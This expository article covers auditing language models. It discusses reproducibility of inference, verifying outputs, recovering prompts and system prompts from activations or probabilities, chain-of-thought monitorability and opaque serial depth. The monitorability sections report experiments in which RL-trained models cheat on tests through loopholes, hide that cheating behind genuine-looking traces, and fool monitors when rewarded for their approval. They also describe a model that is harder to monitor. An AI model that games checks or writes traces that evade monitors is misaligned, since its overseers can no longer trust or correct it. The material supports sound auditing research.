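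Thinking Machines Lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the highest-scoring token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

Hardware also affects a model's output. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. When one reasoning model ran in bfloat16 on a set of competition maths problems, its accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across these combinations, and its answer length had a standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens. With 32-bit numbers, both figures fell to zero on that test, though small differences remained on others. The answers diverged where two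 tokens were almost tied. In one example, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one run, while on another "have" was at 46.65% and "know" at 46.64%.

These figures overstate the problem for an investigator who replays a recorded text. When a model generates text, one changed token can change the text that follows. In a replay, the recorded tokens are the input, so the recomputed activations should usually stay close to the originals. *MarginGate* (2026) supports this, finding no measurable drift in the key-value cache before the first changed token. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, may be an exception. Karvonen and colleagues note that which parts process a token can depend on the other requests in the batch, which an investigator may not have.

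### Making results repeat exactly

A saved seed reproduces the random draws but doesn't prevent rounding differences. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that preventing them requires software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used such software, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the software took 42 seconds, compared with 26 for the standard software. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

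Later methods try to reduce the overhead. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text as usual, checks it with a fixed calculation, and goes back if the two disagree. *MarginGate* checks only the steps where the leading tokens are nearly tied, which were about 19% of steps on one model and 15% on another. The method works only when the model always takes the highest-scoring token. *BlockLock* (2026) keeps the batch size fixed, and reports that current serving systems still don't produce reproducible results in practice.

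*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that the obstacles to exact repetition are engineering problems, not fundamental limits. That conclusion is convincing for a company that controls its own servers. An auditor who replays a session years later on different chips will probably have to accept small differences, because these methods don't guarantee the same numbers across hardware and software versions.

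### Checking an output despite rounding

An auditor may want to know whether a recorded answer came from the model a company says it used. Karvonen and colleagues developed a test for this that requires the random seed. Many systems sample by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. Someone with the weights and the seed can recompute these totals and measure how far the recorded token's total fell below the highest.

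Suppose "window", "program" and "door" have scores of 3, 2 and 0, and the seed gives random numbers of 0.2, 1.25 and −0.1. The totals are 3.2, 3.25 and −0.1, so the auditor expects "program". If the record has "window", its total is only 0.05 lower, which rounding could explain. If the record has "door", its total is 3.35 lower, which suggests that the company used a different model, seed or setting.

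In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when both sides ran the same configuration. With 300 tokens, the test could almost perfectly detect a model whose weights had been rounded to 4 bits, but it typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect subtler changes. When the honest runs included several chip setups, the basic version of the test could not reliably detect a small change in one model's temperature, although an adjusted version could.

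A second test compares compressed copies of the activations and can detect the 4-bit model from just two tokens. However, a dishonest company could pass it by writing any text, running the correct model over it and submitting the genuine activations. A match therefore shows that the activations fit the text but doesn't show that the model generated it. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both tests when the auditor needs high confidence.

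Customers of a closed model can't run either test, because both require the weights. Cryptographic proofs could avoid this problem but are far too slow. For a 2,000-token answer from a model with 13 billion parameters, the figures that Karvonen and colleagues cite add up to about 41 days of computation.

### Why different prompts leave different activations

Suppose an investigator has the weights and some saved activations but no text. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) study this case for decoder-only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They prove that, with probability 1, no two prompts give such a network the same last-token state, the list of numbers the final layer computes at the last position. The model calculates its next-token probabilities from this list.

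Different prompts can produce different activations even though many steps inside a transformer are many-to-one, because those steps merge points in a continuous space and the possible prompts occupy only a finite number of those points. For example, if a network with a single weight w turns one prompt into w² and another into 3w, the two outputs are equal only when w is exactly 0 or 3. Training starts from random weights, and a number drawn from a continuous range has zero probability of being exactly 0 or 3.

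The proof extends this reasoning to a full network in four steps:

1. If every component is smooth in a strict sense (real-analytic), so is the distance between two prompts' states, as a function of the weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that a random draw has no chance of hitting it.
2. The distance isn't zero everywhere, because some choice of weights separates the two prompts. For example, the last position can attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ.
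3. A step of training can stretch or bend a region of possible weights, but it almost never flattens one onto a thin set. The probability of a collision therefore stays at zero after any finite number of steps.
4. A finite context window allows only finitely many prompts, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The guarantee doesn't cover weights that someone has edited. If a dishonest developer gives two tokens exactly the same starting numbers, prompts that differ only in those tokens produce identical activations everywhere.

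Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in trained models. They compared the last-token states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none. The closest pair in the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62 apart, well above their collision threshold of one millionth. They then took the ten prompts with the closest states, added every possible next token to each, and compared the resulting states. On Gemma3-1B this made more than 343 billion pairs, and they again found no collisions.

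### Recovering the text one token at a time

An investigator who knows that only one prompt fits a state still has to find that prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens. SIPIT, an algorithm from the same paper, avoids searching through all of them by using the saved states at every position. The state at each position depends only on the token there and the tokens before it, so the investigator can work from left to right. They try candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first saved state, keep that token, and move on to the second.

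This takes at most 100 × 50,000 = 5 million one-step checks. It usually takes far fewer, because SIPIT uses gradients (calculations of how a small change in the input would change the state) to choose which tokens to try first. On two models, it tried about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, 100 tokens would need around 10,000 checks.

SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly on GPT-2 Small. It took an average of 28 seconds per prompt, compared with more than an hour when the algorithm tried tokens in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

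SIPIT can still find the right token when the saved states contain errors, as long as the error is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. States from early layers may leave less room for error. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair of prompts was only 0.001 apart.

A company that deletes a conversation but keeps these activations may therefore still hold the text. Nikolaou and colleagues mention a leaked key-value cache as one possible source, and argue that stored activations should have the same legal protection as the prompts that produced them.

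### What exact arithmetic leaves out

The theorem assumes exact real numbers, but computers store a limited number of digits. A last-token state with 4,096 activations of 16 bits can take at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ different values. With a vocabulary of 100,000, there are about 2⁶⁶⁴³⁸ possible texts of 4,000 tokens, so some of them must share a state. Most of these texts are meaningless strings of tokens, and ordinary prompts may never share a state. But the claim that no two prompts share a last-token state can't be literally true of a model that stores its state this way and accepts inputs this long. SIPIT avoids this limit because it has a separate state for every token.

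The theorem also doesn't cover models with rounded weights, so the evidence there comes from experiments. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. They say rounding more than doubled the smallest distance between states. Their figures support this for all three models at 8 bits, but for only one at 4 bits.

Whether an investigator can recover a prompt also depends on which activations they have. According to the theorem, the last-token state alone identifies the prompt, but SIPIT needs the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for the last state alone to future work. An investigator who has only that state may know that just one prompt fits it but have no practical way to find it.

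### Searching with gradients

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on GPT-2. Their method also works from left to right and needs the last-layer state at every position. At each position, it starts with a list of numbers that need not match any real token and adjusts them until the model's state is close to the saved one. It then looks for nearby tokens and tests them.

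With up to 1,000 adjustments and 2,000 candidate tokens per position, the method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly. With 2,000 adjustments and 10,000 candidates, it recovered 97.5%. Słowikowski and Majewski attribute the improvement to the wider choice of candidates, but in another test the extra adjustments alone raised exact recovery to about 84%.

Most errors involved common function words, which have many close neighbours among the model's tokens. The method almost perfectly recovered words that carry more of the content, so an investigator might learn what a message was about but miss a small word that changes its meaning.

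The investigator can detect these errors without the original text by running each recovered token through the model and comparing the result with the saved state. Correct recoveries matched almost exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumped, and by the end of the text the total was roughly ten billion times larger than for correct recoveries.

SIPIT is still the better choice for recovering text. On the same 100 prompts, it made no errors and took 0.65 seconds per token, while the gradient method took 17.8 or 30.6 seconds, depending on its settings. The gradient results are useful mainly because they show that a method can fail to find the answer even when only one exists.

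### Prompts from next-token probabilities

Some observers receive a model's next-token probabilities but not its activations. These probabilities can contain all the information in the final hidden state, as Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) show in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*.

To produce the score for token i, the model multiplies each number in the final state h by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Writing those weights as wᵢ, the score is wᵢ · h. The total that the model divides by to get probabilities is the same for every token, so it cancels when the observer compares two tokens, i and k:

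ln p(i) − ln p(k) = (wᵢ − wₖ) · h

With probabilities of 70.5% for "window" and 3.5% for "door", the left side is about 3, which is the difference between their scores. Each comparison gives one linear equation about the hidden state. If the state has D numbers, an observer who knows the output weights can solve for it with D independent equations. An observer without the weights can recover the state "up to a linear map", meaning multiplied by an unknown matrix that preserves all the information. Some tokens add almost nothing new, so Nazir and colleagues use 100 more tokens than the minimum to avoid losing information.

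In exact arithmetic, the probabilities could therefore identify the final state, and the final state could identify the prompt. But SIPIT can't recover the prompt, because the observer has states only from the end of the hidden prompt onwards. Nazir and colleagues instead trained a second language model to guess the prompt from the probabilities at many steps of the answer. Later steps help because models often repeat or paraphrase parts of their prompts.

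The table shows how often this method recovered the exact prompt given to Llama 2 Chat, compared with an earlier method that uses only the output text.

| Hidden prompts | From probabilities | From text alone |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions similar to the training data | 51% | 21% |
| Requests for code | 60% | 17% |
| Messages to a chat assistant | 13% | 1% |

Prompts may be harder to recover from newer models. On Llama 3 Instruct, a version of the method that used fewer steps recovered 33%, 22% and 5% of the same kinds of prompts. Nazir and colleagues suggest that more thorough safety and instruction-following training may be the reason.

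System prompts were much harder to recover, although they are what many observers most want to see. On two collections of them, the method scored 38 and 34 out of 100 for overlap with the true wording. After further training on 50 examples from each collection, the scores rose to 51 and 44. With that much overlap, an observer might be able to tell a prompt's subject, but not whether it contains a particular sentence.

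The method also needs thousands of probabilities at each step, about 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo by one estimate of its size. A company that returns only a few probabilities can stop users from working out the rest by removing the setting that lets them raise or lower a chosen token's score.

### What survives in text alone

Text alone often reveals much of a prompt's wording, but not the exact prompt. The text-only method recovered 17% of the requests for code exactly but scored 80 out of 100 for overlap. Its overlap score was 43 on the messages to a chat assistant, and 25 and 32 on the two collections of system prompts to Llama 2 Chat. The score of 32 is within the margin of error of the score from probabilities, so having the probabilities doesn't always help much.

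Methods based on text can also work better on an unfamiliar model than methods based on probabilities. Nazir and colleagues used guessing models trained on Llama 2 to recover instructions given to Mistral 7B. The one that read text scored 61 for overlap, and the one that read probabilities scored 38.

An observer who has the model's weights can test a guessed prompt by running the model on it. If the model is very unlikely to produce the recorded answer from that prompt, the guess is probably wrong. A match is much weaker evidence when the record contains only text, because different hidden prompts can lead to identical answers.

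### Where the input disappears

A model's activations can preserve its input even though its output hides its internal state, because most of the information is lost when the model chooses a token. Suppose an assistant gives "window", "program" and "door" scores of 3, 2 and 0 without the secret line about travel insurance, and 2.9, 2.1 and 0 with it. Someone who can see the probabilities would see that adding the line lowers "window" from 70.5% to 66.5%. If the model always chooses the highest-scoring token, a user sees "window" both times.

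The activations still contain the line. An auditor with the weights and the saved states at every position could use SIPIT to recover it word for word, but would need other methods to find out what the model computes from it.

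## Using the model's written reasoning as evidence

Different computations can lead to the same answer, and a model's reasoning trace sometimes reveals which one took place. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer in a test of dangerous chemistry knowledge. It may not know the right answer, or it may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. If the trace contains the right answer followed by a decision to give a different one, the auditor has strong evidence of sandbagging. The auditor learns less from a trace that contains only a muddled attempt, because a trace is not a complete record of the computation.

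### What a trace leaves out

A reasoning trace consists of tokens, so it loses most of the information in the activations that produced it, just as the answer does. The model can also do part of the reasoning in its activations without writing it down, or reach an answer first and write a justification afterwards. Researchers call a trace faithful if it accurately reflects the computation behind the answer.

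Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), most of them at OpenAI, argue in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* that complete faithfulness is too strict a standard and hard or impossible to measure. In their example, a model skips writing "2 × 2 = 4" in the middle of a long multiplication. Its trace is not fully faithful, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 = 4 can still follow it. The researchers prefer to measure monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a stated property of the model's behaviour. This requires the trace to contain the relevant information and the monitor to understand it.

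A gap in the trace does no harm if the monitor can fill it in. Suppose the assistant with the secret line about travel insurance writes "compare the main insurers, then recommend one" and names the partner firm. The monitor can't work out from general knowledge why the assistant chose that firm. The trace might still be good evidence on other questions, such as whether the assistant considered the customer's budget.

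### The most that a trace can add

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, calculate a limit on how much a trace can help. They write X for the prompt, Z for the trace, O for the output and Y for the property, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output. They then compare the best possible monitor that reads the prompt and the trace with the best possible monitor that reads only the prompt. The gain in accuracy, δ, satisfies:

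0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y;Z|X))

Here I(Y;Z|X) is the information the trace adds about the property beyond what the prompt gives, measured in nats (natural logarithms; 1 nat is about 1.44 bits). If the trace adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.04 = 0.2, or 20 percentage points. A monitor that is right 60% of the time from the prompt alone could therefore reach at most 80% by reading the trace.

In the proof, the monitor guesses the most likely answer, so its accuracy is the average probability of that answer. Reading the trace changes the probabilities, and Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, limits the total change in terms of the information gained. Anwar and colleagues allow the probability of the best guess to rise by the whole of this change. But probabilities add up to 1, so a rise in one answer must come with an equal fall in the others, and the best guess can gain at most half of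 the total. The limit for 0.02 nats is therefore 10 percentage points. A trace can reach this limit if, for example, the property is as likely as not before the monitor reads the trace, and each trace shifts the odds to 60–40 in one direction or the other. The trace then carries about 0.02 nats, and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

High accuracy requires much more information from the trace than moderate accuracy does. Anwar and colleagues use Fano's inequality to show that, for a yes-or-no property that starts at even odds, the trace must supply at least 0.12 bits for 70% accuracy, 0.53 bits for 90% and 0.92 bits for 99%.

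These limits concern the gain over a monitor that sees only the prompt. A perfect monitor that saw both the prompt and the output would gain nothing from the trace, because in this framework the prompt and output contain everything that affects the property. Real monitors can still benefit, because the trace may make explicit what is hard to find in the output. For example, a sentence in the trace about returning the expected values for two tests is easier to spot than the few lines of code that do it.

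The framework may not apply to sandbagging, because a wrong answer doesn't show whether the model gave it on purpose. Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether their analysis covers properties of the computation or of the model itself. Reasoning traces could be most useful for judging these properties, since even a perfect reading of the output might not reveal them.

### Why an informative trace can miss the property

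A trace can reveal a lot about the output without revealing anything about the property. Anwar and colleagues split the information as follows:

I(O;Z|X) = I(Y;Z|X) + I(O;Z|Y,X)

The left side is all the information the trace adds about the output. The right side divides that information into information about the property and information about the output's other features. Suppose a coding agent is equally likely to use Python or JavaScript and, independently, equally likely to copy data to an outside server or not. A trace that mentions only the language carries 1 bit about the output and 0 bits about the copying.

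In an example from the paper, a trace correctly describes a recursive algorithm, but the finished program crashes because of a detail the model chose later, while writing the code. A monitor could fully understand the trace and still not foresee the crash.

Even when a model can't solve a problem without writing out its reasoning, the trace is not guaranteed to make a particular property easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues prove this, though they cite earlier experiments in which such tasks were easier to monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) argues the same and separates questions about the steps a model took from questions about its output. This limits a common argument for trusting traces, which is that a trace the model needs must carry information about the output. An auditor should therefore check monitorability for the property in question.

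### Misreading the trace and misjudging the output

A monitor that reads a trace has to predict what the model will output and judge whether that output has the property. Anwar and colleagues call errors in the prediction the information gap and errors in the judgment the elicitation error. Both measure, in nats, how far the monitor's probabilities are from the true ones. Compared with the best possible monitor, a real one loses at most:

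√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error))

If each error is 0.01 nats, the loss is at most 20 percentage points.

Suppose a model plans to pass two tests by storing their answers, but its trace contains only "use the lookup approach". A monitor that predicts a general solution has misread the trace. Another monitor might correctly predict that the program will return stored answers, but misjudge that output by failing to classify it as cheating.

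Information gaps and misjudgments have different remedies. A monitor that is familiar with the model's writing will misread it less often, and in theory a copy of the model has no information gap. A more capable monitor, more computing time or a clearer definition of cheating can reduce misjudgments, which Anwar and colleagues expect to be the larger problem with current models. None of these remedies helps if the model left the relevant information out of the trace.

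### Training experiments in code and mathematics

Anwar and colleagues tested how training affects traces in small open models with 7 billion parameters. They trained the models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to produce outputs that earn a high score. Each task had a loophole that let a cheating answer score as well as a genuine one.

In the coding task, the model saw two tests and was scored on passing them. It could write a general program or store the two expected answers, and the researchers used a third, hidden test to tell which it had done. They first trained the model briefly on examples of cheating so that it would try both approaches. In the maths task, the checker accepted the correct answer or any negative number. The questions were hard, and the system prompt contained a hint about the loophole. In a third task, the model had to translate mathematical statements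 into Lean, a formal language that a computer can check. The translation only had to compile, so a trivial statement with the wrong meaning would pass.

A separate model, the monitor, read the prompt and the trace and judged whether the answer was a cheat. The researchers compared training on the task score alone, on the task score plus a reward for convincing the monitor that the answer was genuine, and on those two plus a reward for informative traces. The table shows averages from the end of training.

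| Task | Reward | Monitor was right | Answers that cheated | Genuine solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Task score | 92.5% | 95.7% | 3.3% |
| Code | Plus monitor's approval | 28.5% | 72.0% | 25.4% |
| Code | Plus informative trace | 88.9% | 11.9% | 71.2% |
| Maths | Task score | 31.9% | 99.1% | 0.6% |
| Maths | Plus monitor's approval | 6.4% | 96.9% | 1.4% |
| Maths | Plus informative trace | 94.3% | 1.3% | 19.0% |
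| Lean | Task score | 16.0% | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Lean | Plus monitor's approval | 0.8% | 98.4% | 0.6% |
| Lean | Plus informative trace | 51.2% | 25.8% | 23.3% |

The monitor's accuracy fell sharply on the maths and Lean tasks even when training rewarded only the task score and not the trace. The traces looked like genuine work, often with correct intermediate steps, but the output then used the loophole. A model needs no reasoning to answer with a negative number, which may be why the traces didn't reveal the loophole. The monitor's accuracy stayed high on the coding task, so this loss isn't inevitable.

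A clear and detailed trace can be misleading. Rewarding the monitor's approval made the monitor less accurate on all three tasks. Another model rated the traces for legibility and for coverage of the steps leading to the answer, each from 0 to 4. Legibility stayed above 3.9 throughout. On the maths task, coverage rose from 2.1 to 3.3 when training rewarded the monitor's approval, while the monitor's accuracy fell from 32% to 6%.

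### Rewarding informative traces

To reward informative traces, Anwar and colleagues had the model attempt each prompt 16 times and checked how well each trace predicted its own output. For each attempt, the reward is based on:

ln P(output | its own trace) − ln (average of P(output | trace) over all 16 traces)

If an output has a probability of 80% given its own trace and 20% on average across the 16 traces, the difference in log probability is ln 4, or about 1.39 nats. If the output is equally probable given every trace, the difference is zero. The researchers adjust the difference for the output's length and cap it. The method doesn't require anyone to label which answers involved cheating.

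The share of coding answers that cheated fell to 12%, from 72% when training rewarded the task score and the monitor's approval. On the maths task, cheating never became common. On the Lean task, the share fell from 98% to 26%, and a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, improved similarly.

The monitor was right 89% of the time on the coding task, 94% on the maths task and 51% on the Lean task. Always answering "not cheating" would have been right about 88%, 99% and 74% of the time, so the monitor did better only on the coding task, and only slightly. The fall in cheating is therefore better evidence for the method than the monitor's accuracy is.

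The reward might also have encouraged the model to copy its answer into the trace. On the Lean task, 53% of traces contained the entire output, but removing the copied text changed the monitor's accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points on any task. A deeper limitation is that the reward measures information about the whole output, so a higher reward doesn't guarantee that the trace contains more information about a particular property. It also depends on what the model can predict from the trace, so it could in theory reward notation that only the model understands. Anwar and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

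### Monitors with and without the trace

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. They are of three types:

- Intervention evaluations change something in the model's input, such as adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor then has to find evidence of that influence.
- Process evaluations use problems with only a few valid routes to a solution. Human experts list the routes, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
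- Outcome-property evaluations use a property that the researchers can measure reliably, such as whether a program exploits a flaw in its tests. The monitor has to predict the property from the trace, the actions or both.

The main score multiplies the share of real cases the monitor catches by the share of innocent cases it clears, with some adjustments for interventions. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that never raises an alarm scores zero, even when cheating is so rare that its plain accuracy would be high.

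In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning trace did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and outputs. In tests on one OpenAI model, o4-mini, extra computing time also helped monitors more when they could see the trace. These comparisons used raw traces, so they don't show how well a customer could monitor a model using a summary.

Longer reasoning traces were generally easier to monitor. A small model that reasons for longer can match a larger model that reasons briefly, and is often easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power. OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax". OpenAI also found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, helped, especially when the monitor could read the new trace as well as the new answer.

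Monitorability was very low, however, on Scruples, which tests whether a monitor can detect sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). OpenAI found no material decline in monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs, so such training doesn't always damage traces. This is consistent with the results on the maths and Lean tasks, where a deliberate loophole earned high scores.

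Testing a monitor on misbehaviour also requires the model to misbehave. In the intervention evaluations, OpenAI runs each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and chance alone can make the two sets differ. At first, monitorability for sandbagging seemed to fall late in one training run, but Guan and colleagues found that many of the supposed cases were noise. They now use 60% of the runs to find real effects and the other 40% to score the monitor, and they report no score when too few problems show an effect. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes a similar problem in applying the released evaluations to a Google model. The model never misbehaved on the one public outcome-property test, so the test could not measure how well a monitor catches misbehaviour.

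### The decline with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning trace and better at controlling what it writes there. The decline also affects monitors that see both the trace and Astra's actions, the kind OpenAI uses in deployment. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

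OpenAI measures a model's control over its reasoning trace by asking it to follow instructions about how it writes the trace. According to the system card figures in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a critical commentary, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of traces between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had earlier presented weak control as reassuring in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, and Astra's results remove much of that reassurance. But control is not a direct measure of monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the kind of control and the evaluation.

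Astra's lower monitorability doesn't mean that it misbehaves more. OpenAI reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. If the system that raised those flags relied on traces, some of the reduction could come from missed cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how often the model reasons about being graded or monitored. This measure has a similar problem because it counts only reasoning that the model writes down, as OpenAI stressed in a revision six days after publication.

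OpenAI's strongest warnings come mainly from tests that told Astra to avoid detection, which are weaker evidence about ordinary use. OpenAI found no sign that the model can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text, and suggests that the danger may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* disputes this with an analogy. Someone planning a revolution could write train times and prices in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as they leave out the plan. In Anwar and colleagues' terms, the notebook contains plenty of information about what the person will do but very little about the property the police care about.

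The cause of the decline is also disputed. OpenAI attributes it to Astra's greater intelligence, which lets the model do more with less written reasoning. It rules out direct pressure on the trace and changes to the model's architecture as causes. The commentary argues that the drop is too large for improved capability alone to explain, and suggests several other causes, including a design that allows more computation outside the text. The UK AI Security Institute could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, so outside evidence is limited. If OpenAI is right, more capable models will probably be even harder to monitor. If training or design choices caused much of the drop, developers may be able to reverse it.

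### Keeping traces out of the reward

Guan and colleagues say that OpenAI aims to avoid strong optimisation pressure directly on its models' reasoning traces. One way is to hide the trace from the automated graders used in training, so that the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look innocent. Experiments by Anwar and colleagues support this precaution, since the monitor's accuracy collapsed on all three tasks when training rewarded the model for gaining the monitor's approval.

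Leaving a model's reasoning traces out of the reward does not guarantee that they will be informative. The maths and Lean traces deteriorated when the reward did not depend on them, and OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on Astra's traces. An auditor should ask whether graders saw the traces, but should test the finished model even if they did not.

### How much weight to put on a trace

The case for relying on reasoning traces is that monitors with access to them have usually outperformed monitors that see only actions. A trace can also reveal a motive that no action does. OpenAI uses traces to find misbehaviour during training and in its internal agents.

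Critics reply that the evidence is getting worse while companies still depend on it. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* argues that OpenAI should already have less confidence in its monitors, and that some of its evidence for Astra's good behaviour relies on the same weakened traces. OpenAI accepts part of this criticism, and its safety overview calls for auditing methods that use more than the trace. Several OpenAI researchers had co-written a 2025 paper that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile", as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* points out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting group, has urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide monitorability standard, according to Fortune (2026).

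The critics' argument is strongest against treating a clean trace as proof of innocence. Suppose 1 session in 100 contains a violation, and a monitor catches 80% of violations while raising a false alarm in 1% of innocent sessions. After an alarm, the probability of a violation rises from 1% to about 45%, which is enough to justify an investigation. After a clean result, it falls to about 0.2%. If a new model's traces contain less evidence of violations and the monitor catches only 40% of them, the probability after a clean result is about 0.6%, three times as high. A clean trace may look the same in both cases, so the auditor needs a catch rate measured on the current model and for the property in question.

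## Reading computation that is never written down

An auditor who finds nothing suspicious in a reasoning trace still needs to know how much the model could have worked out without writing it down. That limit depends on the model's design, and an outsider can estimate it without reading the model's activations.

### The longest unread path

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind propose a measure of this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable step. They treat a network as a circuit of simple operations that each take at most two numbers, and count the operations along the longest path between readable points. Operations that can happen at the same time count once, because depth measures how many steps must happen in sequence,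 not total work.

Their smallest example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at once (1 step), adds the results in pairs (2 steps) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 4.
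- The output unit multiplies and adds in the same way but applies no function, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is therefore 9. Suppose this network runs 100 times, with each output becoming the next input. If every output is a word that an observer can read, the longest unread path is still 9 steps. An ordinary transformer works like this, because it must produce a token before starting another pass through its layers. If the network instead passes the raw number back to itself, the unread path runs through all 100 rounds and is 900 steps long. Both versions can do the same amount of step-by-step work, but an observer sees intermediate results only in the version that outputs words.

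Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate depths of 4,490 for the smallest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. These are upper limits, since a more efficient circuit might do the same computation in fewer steps. Longer texts barely increase the depth. Doubling the length adds only 8 steps for the smallest model, because adding twice as many numbers in pairs takes one more round.

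Other designs behave very differently. In the table, L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens, R the number of reasoning steps, and D the number of activations in a layer's output for one token.

| Design | Depth grows in proportion to |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L × (log T + log D) |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
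| Model that feeds vectors back in place of reasoning tokens | L × R × (log T + log D) |
| Model with a lasting memory of saved activations | No limit |

The measured depth depends heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds, passing both tokens and vectors from each round to the next. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* gives it a depth of 608,016 if nobody can read what passes between rounds, which is 28.6 times the depth of the corresponding Gemma 4 model. If those states are readable, the ratio falls to 1.1. The researchers found that they could restrict each vector to its few most likely tokens without hurting the model's test scores, and that most of the more likely tokens were guesses at nearby words of the final text. This is decent evidence that the lower ratio is right, though only for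 this model. They warn that a different design, or much more reinforcement learning, could make the vectors harder to read.

The same paper gives a calculated depth of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. This casts doubt on an earlier suggestion by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, based on one test model, that mixture-of-experts designs probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. Depth seems to depend on the details of each model, so an auditor should calculate it rather than infer it from the type of design.

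### A stricter rule for what counts as readable

Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, has tried to remove some of the judgment from the measure. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts a step as readable only if the model learned to produce human-understandable output at that step during its original training, nobody has since added new kinds of output, and nobody has changed the model to treat the output as some other type of data. Vectors and invented tokens with no human meaning fail this test.

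For a standard transformer with L layers, D activations per token in each layer and a text of T tokens, their measure is roughly:

depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

With 60 layers, 8,192 activations and a text of 131,072 tokens, this gives a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. Doubling the number of activations raises the depth by less than 5%. Running the same 60 layers twice before each token doubles the depth to 10,320, and feeding vectors back for 1,000 reasoning steps raises it to about 5 million. Sheffield and colleagues report that no open-weight model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000. They and DeepMind use different counting rules, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

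Sheffield and colleagues' definition ignores whether people can understand the trace, so tokens still count as readable even if reinforcement learning turns a model's reasoning into gibberish. They chose this so that a company can calculate the depth before training a model. They acknowledge as a flaw that DeepSeek-V4-Pro gets a high score because it does some long chains of operations that take very little compute. They don't consider this a real concern, but they find the higher depth of Kimi-K3, another open model, somewhat worrying.

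### The proposal to report depth

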